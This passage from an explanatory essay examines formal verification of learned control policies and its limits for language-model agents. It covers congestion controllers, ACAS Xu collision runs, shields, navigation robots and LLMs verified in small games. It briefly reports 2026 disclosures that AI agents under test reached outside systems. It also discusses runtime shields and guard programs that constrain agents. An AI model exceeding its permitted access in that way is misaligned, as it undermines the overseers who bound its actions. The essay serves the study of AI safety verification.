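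For Pensieve, the solvers settled most queries when each input could vary over the middle 60% or 80% of its range, and timed out much more often at the full range. A smaller version of the network, with 27,142 parameters, produced about 45% fewer unknown results than one with 103,174, although the two reached almost the same reward in training. More training did not always help, because some queries that a solver had proved safe for one version of the network became unsafe in a later one.

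The Aurora results show how much the range matters. With each input limited to 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three properties. At the full range, one solver found violations of all three, and the other two ran out of time. Seventy percent may sound like most of the possible inputs, but with nine inputs it covers only

0.7⁹ ≈ 4%

of the input space. The researchers trimmed both ends of each range, so the proofs leave out the extreme conditions in which a controller is most likely to surprise its designer.

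The method found at least one fault that looks serious. In a version of CMARS with 30 possible allocation levels, changing the inputs by no more than 0.001, on scales from 0 to 1, raised the allocation from 3 units to 29, even though the network had few active devices and little traffic. Ordinary measurement noise could plausibly cause such a jump, and an attacker could try to cause it. A designer who had written rules only for overload would have missed this fault.

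Some earlier proofs covered ranges of inputs. In their proof about DeepRM, the job scheduler, Amir and colleagues let all twenty measurements of resource use take any value from 0 to 1. Eliyahu and colleagues allowed any sending ratio from 2 upwards in their heavy-loss requirements for Aurora. Zangooei and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that earlier tools, including whiRL, could check only "point properties", in which the input and the expected action are fixed. Their criticism is fairer for the later Pensieve proof, which fixed the video buffer and went through the download times one by one.

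More importantly, earlier properties named an action to require or avoid, while diffRL only compares two actions. The designer only has to know that a faster connection should not make the resolution much worse, not which resolution is right. This is an advantage in reinforcement learning, where nobody has a list of correct actions.

The tolerances weaken the guarantees, though. In the Pensieve queries, measured throughput rises by at most 0.01 on the input's scale, and a drop of one or two resolution levels is acceptable. A policy could therefore go from the best resolution to the worst in drops of two, two and one levels while throughput rises by 0.03, without violating the property.

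### Acceptable decisions and bad outcomes

A proof about one decision covers every run that leads to that decision, but not what happens afterward. This is enough for a rule like "never raise the rate when half the packets are missing", which one query over all such inputs can check for runs of any length. Ruling out a collision takes more, because a collision depends on what the environment does after each action.

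The earlier robot examples used four policies: the careful one, v = max(0, 0.5d − 0.5); the one that can reverse, v = 0.5d − 0.5; the retrained one, v = 0.5d; and the stationary one, v = 0. All four are monotone, since a greater distance never makes the robot move less. They are also robust, since a change in distance alters the move by at most half as much. A tool like diffRL could prove both properties for each policy at every distance.

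If the robots start 2 metres from the wall and permanently drift toward it by 0.1 metres per step, the retrained robot hits the wall at step four, the careful one at step thirteen and the stationary one at step twenty. Only the robot that can reverse avoids the wall. Monotonicity and robustness cannot distinguish it from the other three, because neither property's definition includes the drift.

Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a network with a constant output would satisfy their properties trivially but be useless. They therefore recommend the checks for agents that already perform well in training, and they present the properties as safety checks, not as guarantees of effectiveness. But the properties don't guarantee safety either, since the retrained robot moves, responds sensibly to distance and still crashes.

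ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a more realistic case. In an early prototype, neural networks replaced a large table of scores for five commands: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The networks learned by imitating the table, not by trial and error, but they act repeatedly in a closed loop, as a DRL policy does.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these networks to test a new solver that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. They proved several requirements about single decisions, including that the network does not prefer "no alert" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such rules are sensible, and each proof covers infinitely many situations.

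Bak and Tran then examined the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They worked backwards from collisions, rounding the states to keep the analysis finite, and found runs in which the original networks also failed to prevent a collision.

In one of these runs, the other aircraft comes from almost directly behind, about 4,200 feet away. The networks command a weak right turn every second while the gap shrinks by at least 200 feet per second. At about 2,300 feet they switch to a strong right turn. Two seconds later the gap is below 1,800 feet and shrinking by 274 feet per second, with five seconds left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. At that rate, they would then be about 420 feet apart, within the 500 feet that usually defines a near mid-air collision.

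No single command in this sequence looks absurd, since the system turns the drone away and then turns it harder as the danger grows. The run also does not depend on unusual behaviour by the other pilot. The relative heading changes by exactly 1.5 degrees per second during the weak turn and 3 degrees per second during the strong one, as it would if the drone obeyed each command at once and the other aircraft flew straight.

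ACAS Xu shows that a network can satisfy proven rules about single decisions and still make a sequence of decisions that ends in a collision. This does not refute diffRL, because the rules in *Reluplex* concerned selected situations, and nobody claimed that together they excluded a collision. To exclude collisions, a designer has to include the environment's response in the query, which does not always require a long horizon. For the robot that can reverse, checking the invariant d ≥ 0.8 takes one copy of the network and covers runs of any length, but the check requires a bound on the drift.

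## Whether findings about small policies carry over to larger agents

A proof about a policy applies to one network with one set of weights, but it can still be relevant to a different agent in several ways, each of which needs its own evidence. The agent may contain the verified network, or engineers may be able to analyse the agent by the same method. The agent's training may go wrong in ways similar to the policy's. And if small policies with clear tasks break simple rules, people have less reason to assume that larger agents follow them.

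### A verified policy as one part of a system

Suppose a language-model agent runs a warehouse and sends the forward-only robot on errands, while a verified policy drives it. The twelve-step proof for this robot assumed a start between 2 and 4 metres from the wall. If the agent hands over control at 1 metre, the neuron is off and permanent drift carries the robot into the wall at step ten. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the agent handed over control outside the assumed range.

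The policy that can reverse is easier to use in a larger agent, because its proof holds from any distance of at least 0.8 metres. The agent can interrupt and restart that policy any number of times, provided the robot is at least that far away at each restart. The agent can also switch between verified policies if they all preserve this condition.

In both cases, the rest of the system has to stay within the environment model, so the agent must not push the robot further than the modelled drift, replace the policy's commands with its own, or install new weights. Someone has to enforce these conditions separately. Dalrymple and colleagues' plan for AI-designed policies similarly requires that the system designing the policies have no other way to affect the power grid. The guarantee also covers only the stated property, so a verified congestion controller would pace the transmission of stolen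 data as well as that of any other data.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested learned policies combined with a shield, a program that checks each action and replaces any that would break a rule. They took the five best of more than 250 policies for a simple navigation task. None had collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found inputs that would make each one crash. Without a shield, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%. The shield cut the rates to zero and changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but checking every action added an overhead of 31 to 40 times.

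To reduce that overhead, the researchers used a verifier to find the regions where the policy is provably safe, and turned the shield on only outside them. The guarantee depends on the policy's proof within those regions and on the shield everywhere else. It also requires a safe action to exist whenever the shield intervenes. The forward-only robot has no such action near the wall under permanent drift, so no shield could keep it safe there.

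Developers can also verify everything except the network. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that treat the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", a component that may choose any available action. Suppose the surrounding program refuses to make a payment until the user has logged in. Software can check that no sequence of choices by the language model leads to a payment before login. The result still holds if the developer installs a new model, because the proof doesn't depend on the weights. For the same reason, it can't show how the model behaves or anything that depends on the model's judgement, such as whether the payment goes to the right person.

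### A language model as the policy

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, included the language model's own choices in the proof. They tested five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in three small games. In their notation, the policy is

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

where I describes the state s in a written prompt, f is the language model, and O extracts an action from its reply.

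Their tool starts at the initial state, queries the model for an action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. A program called Storm then calculates the exact probability of ever reaching a bad state. The procedure uses only the network's outputs, so the number of parameters matters only because larger models usually take longer to produce an action. But the tool has to query the model separately for each state, so it lacks the main strength of a solver like the one behind whiRL, which can cover infinitely many states in one query.

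| Game and bad outcome | Probability for the language models | Probability for a deep reinforcement-learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi: runs out of fuel | 1 for three models, 0 for two | 0 |
| Frozen Lake: falls into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for one | 0.18 |
| Stock Market: goes bankrupt | 0.15 for one model, 0 for three, one unfinished after five hours | 0 |

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery grid of sixteen cells, some of them holes, to reach a frisbee in the opposite corner. It moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Mistral 7B was the only model that never fell into a hole, but it reached only four cells, too few to get to the frisbee, which is six moves from the start. Given where the holes are, a policy that reaches only four cells can avoid them only by answering "up" everywhere in the top row, where the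 edge of the grid blocks the move. Mistral therefore passed in the same way as the stationary robot without drift. The zeros in the Stock Market game need similar scrutiny, since a trader who never buys can't go bankrupt.

Some of the results also depend on the code around the model. In the taxi game, the smallest model gave two faulty answers. The parser handles such answers with a default action, which may have contributed to the model's perfect score. A differently worded prompt would define a different policy and require a new check.

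The method works only in environments with finitely many states and actions. The policy is memoryless, so it sees only the current state, and the researchers fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. Even with these restrictions, a small reasoning model took more than four hours on Frozen Lake, which has 17 states including one for the end of the game.

Memory would make the problem far larger. If the agent remembered everything that had happened, each history would count as a separate state. With three possible outcomes per move, even a grid of sixteen cells could produce up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, histories after twenty moves. At one second per reply, checking them all would take 110 years.

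For agents with longer tasks, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a statistical alternative called ProbGuard. It learns from recorded runs how likely an agent is to move from one state to another, then warns when the probability of reaching an unsafe state is too high. This could work for real agents, but its error bounds depend on future runs resembling the recorded ones. Language-model agents can also be described formally in terms of states, transitions and bad outcomes, but so far exhaustive checking of the model's own choices has carried over only to very small environments.

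### Equal rewards, different failures

Small policies may teach a more general lesson about which aspects of behavior a high reward does not determine. For example, in 2021 Amir and colleagues trained copies of Aurora, the congestion controller, that earned equal rewards but responded differently to heavy packet loss. Some copies failed to slow down only if the largest recent sending ratio was at least twice the smallest. Others always slowed down if every ratio lay between 1 and some limit M, but could fail to do so if the range extended slightly beyond M.

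Suppose M is 10. A connection with a steady ratio of 12 could defeat a copy that has the absolute limit, but not one that is sensitive to proportions, because the connection's largest and smallest ratios are equal. A connection whose ratio swings between 3 and 9 could defeat the second copy but not the first. A developer can't tell from the average reward which weakness their copy has.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for policies that behave identically, a much stricter condition than earning similar reward. They trained 100 networks to imitate the same optimal taxi policy, changing only the random seed. The task was to complete five passenger trips without running out of fuel. They compared every state and transition that each network could produce and proved that 82 of the 100 behaved identically. The networks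 still differed internally, for example in whether their output was more sensitive to the fuel level or to the taxi's position.

They then gave five of these networks longer tasks. The table shows the probability of completing every trip.

| Network | 5 trips | 6 trips | 7 trips | 8 trips | 9 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
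| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

A proof that two networks act identically on five trips did not show that they would do so on the sixth. The training data stopped at five trips, so longer tasks put the networks in situations that were not in that data. Many deployed agents also face situations missing from their training data.

Language models can show a similar pattern. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested them on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. The models made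 single judgements and were not agents, so this is only partial support.

Gross and colleagues suggest that text generation could show the effect they found in taxis, since each token is an action. To test this, researchers would need a formal definition of identical behaviour, which is hard to write for open-ended conversation. They could start with several trained copies of one language model in a game like Frozen Lake. The comparison of five language models in such games can't settle this, because those models also differ in design and training data.

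### Hundreds of robots with good records

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, measured how common such hidden faults are. They trained policies for a small wheeled robot that must reach a target without a map, and kept 780 that succeeded in at least 96% of training runs. Each network had 32 hidden neurons and took nine inputs, seven from distance sensors and two giving the direction and distance of the target. The robot could move forward, turn left or turn right.

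For each policy, a verifier checked six requirements. Under three of them, the robot must not drive into an obstacle when another direction is free. Under the other three, it must not turn on the spot endlessly, either alternating left and right or going round in full circles. The sensors are 30 degrees apart and each turn is 30 degrees, so a turn shifts the readings by one place, and the researchers could link successive observations without a map. Checking for full circles required twelve copies of the network, and those queries usually ran for hours. About 10% of all queries timed out, all of them checks for full circles.

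Of the 780 policies, 752 (96%) violated at least one collision requirement, and 778 violated at least one of the six requirements overall. Of the two that passed all six, one was much more cautious and needed twice as much clear space as the other before it would move forward.

The violation share measures something different from the success rates, even though it looks like a reversal of them. A success rate is the share of runs that succeed, while a policy counts as a violation if it fails on a single input, however rare. A policy that succeeds in 96% of training runs may have crashed in some of the others. The collision queries allowed almost any pattern of sensor readings, so some of the counterexamples may seldom occur in a real arena. However, Amir and colleagues confirmed on a physical robot that policies they had flagged misbehaved.

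A lesson drawn from one training algorithm may not hold for another, even on the same task. All 260 policies trained with DDQN violated a collision requirement, compared with 236 of the 260 trained with PPO. But 214 PPO policies could get stuck turning left and right, compared with 145 trained with a third algorithm, Reinforce. The researchers also found 21 cases with DDQN, but only one with PPO, in which a policy satisfied one of the full-circle requirements and a version with more training violated it.

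Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked where such faults lie. In a simple grid world, each of their policies made about 120,000 decisions in testing without a collision. Formal analysis still found unsafe inputs, which made up 0.05% to 0.09% of the input space. If the tested decisions had been spread evenly over that space, about 60 would have led to collisions even at the lower percentage. The unsafe inputs must therefore lie mostly in parts of the input space that the agent rarely reaches.

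In a robot-navigation task, the researchers started each policy near its own unsafe inputs, and collision rates rose from 1% or 2% to around 20%. When they started four of the policies near the unsafe inputs of a fifth, the rates stayed between 1% and 3%. The unsafe regions also moved during the last stages of training, after performance had levelled off. These results suggest that hidden faults are common among small policies, but that an engineer can't use one policy's faults to predict where another's will be. A list of counterexamples from a small network would be even less useful for finding faults in a language model.

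### Choosing which network to deploy

Verification might separate good networks from bad ones when reward can't. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir et al., 2023) develops this idea. The method trains many networks, discards those with low rewards, and specifies a range of inputs outside the training conditions. A verifier then finds the largest possible difference between the outputs of each pair of networks over that range. The method removes the networks whose outputs differ most from the others', on the theory that networks that have learned the task properly should give similar outputs, while bad ones go wrong in different ways.

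The method is practical for small networks. In an extended version of the work, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), all but 12 of the 24,000 queries about Aurora finished within 12 hours.

But policies that agree can still be wrong. Suppose a pool contains two robots that stop 1 metre from the wall and one that can reverse. Within 1 metre of the wall, the first two agree exactly, and the third differs from them by up to 0.5 metres per step. A rule that removes the robot that disagrees with the others would discard the only one that survives permanent drift.

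The taxi networks show that voting can help but has limits. When Gross and colleagues let the five networks vote on each action, the group completed seven trips with certainty, which only one member could do alone. At eight trips the group always failed, although that same member still had a 23% chance of success alone. At every length up to ten trips, the members' suggestions included a perfect sequence of actions, but finding it required a model of the environment.

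Developers can compare several versions of a language-model agent on sample tasks, but no existing verifier can bound how much those versions disagree over every possible input. Developers would have to estimate the disagreement by testing, which could miss the rare inputs that matter most.

### Small policies as the easier case

Even if small and large agents fail in different ways, the small policies' failures are a reason not to trust a large agent just because it does well in ordinary use. The navigation policies had 32 hidden neurons, a clear goal and rules as plain as "don't drive into an obstacle when you can turn". Nearly all of them broke a rule on some input, despite good training records. Trusting an agent with billions of parameters and vaguer instructions should therefore require further evidence about that agent.

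Critics can reply that larger models may fail less often or in different ways. A small policy learns only from its reward, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about obstacles and why people avoid them. The standard is also strict, because one bad input counts as a violation. The results for the 780 robots therefore give no estimate of how often a larger agent would misbehave in use.

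There is some direct evidence on the effect of network size, but only from small networks. Corsi and colleagues trained networks of four sizes on two tasks, kept those with similarly high success rates, and measured the share of the input space that was unsafe. The reported shares are averages over the four best networks of each size.

| Hidden layers | Grid world | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
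| 2 layers of 32 neurons | 0.09% | 1.69% |
| 4 layers of 128 | 0.12% | 2.14% |
| 4 layers of 256 | 0.17% | 2.52% |
| 6 layers of 256 | 0.20% | 4.59% |

The unsafe share rose with network size on both tasks, and the researchers recommend small networks where safety is critical. But in robot navigation, the differences between the three smaller sizes are well within the variation among networks of the same size. The researchers' tool also over-approximates the unsafe region, and such estimates tend to get looser as networks get deeper, so part of the rise may come from the measurement. The largest network had 24 times as many hidden neurons as the smallest and two to three times the unsafe share. Extending that trend to a language model would be guesswork. The diffRL results on network size cover how many queries a solver could settle, not how safe the networks were.

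The games with language models don't settle the question either. Four of the five models did much worse than the small trained policy on Frozen Lake, but nobody had trained them for that game. Results across the five models showed no clear pattern by size. For example, the smallest model avoided running out of fuel in the taxi game, but the largest did not. All five were small language models even by 2025 standards, and much larger ones may well play better.

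The argument is therefore a reason not to presume safety, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of risk. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems. These disclosures are more direct evidence about large agents, and a better reason for caution than any result about a wheeled robot.

Small policies may be more useful for judging the methods that people apply to large ones. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for a violation but offers no guarantee if it finds none. Falsification is usually the only option for a language-model agent with open-ended tasks. On a small policy, researchers can run both and measure how much the search misses. Amir and colleagues did this with the navigation policies, using a standard search that follows the network's gradients towards bad behaviour. The verifier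 showed that 2,126 of the collision requirements it checked could fail. The search found violations of only 1,421 of these, so it missed a third of the faults in networks with 32 hidden neurons. For a larger agent, no verifier can provide the full count needed for this comparison.
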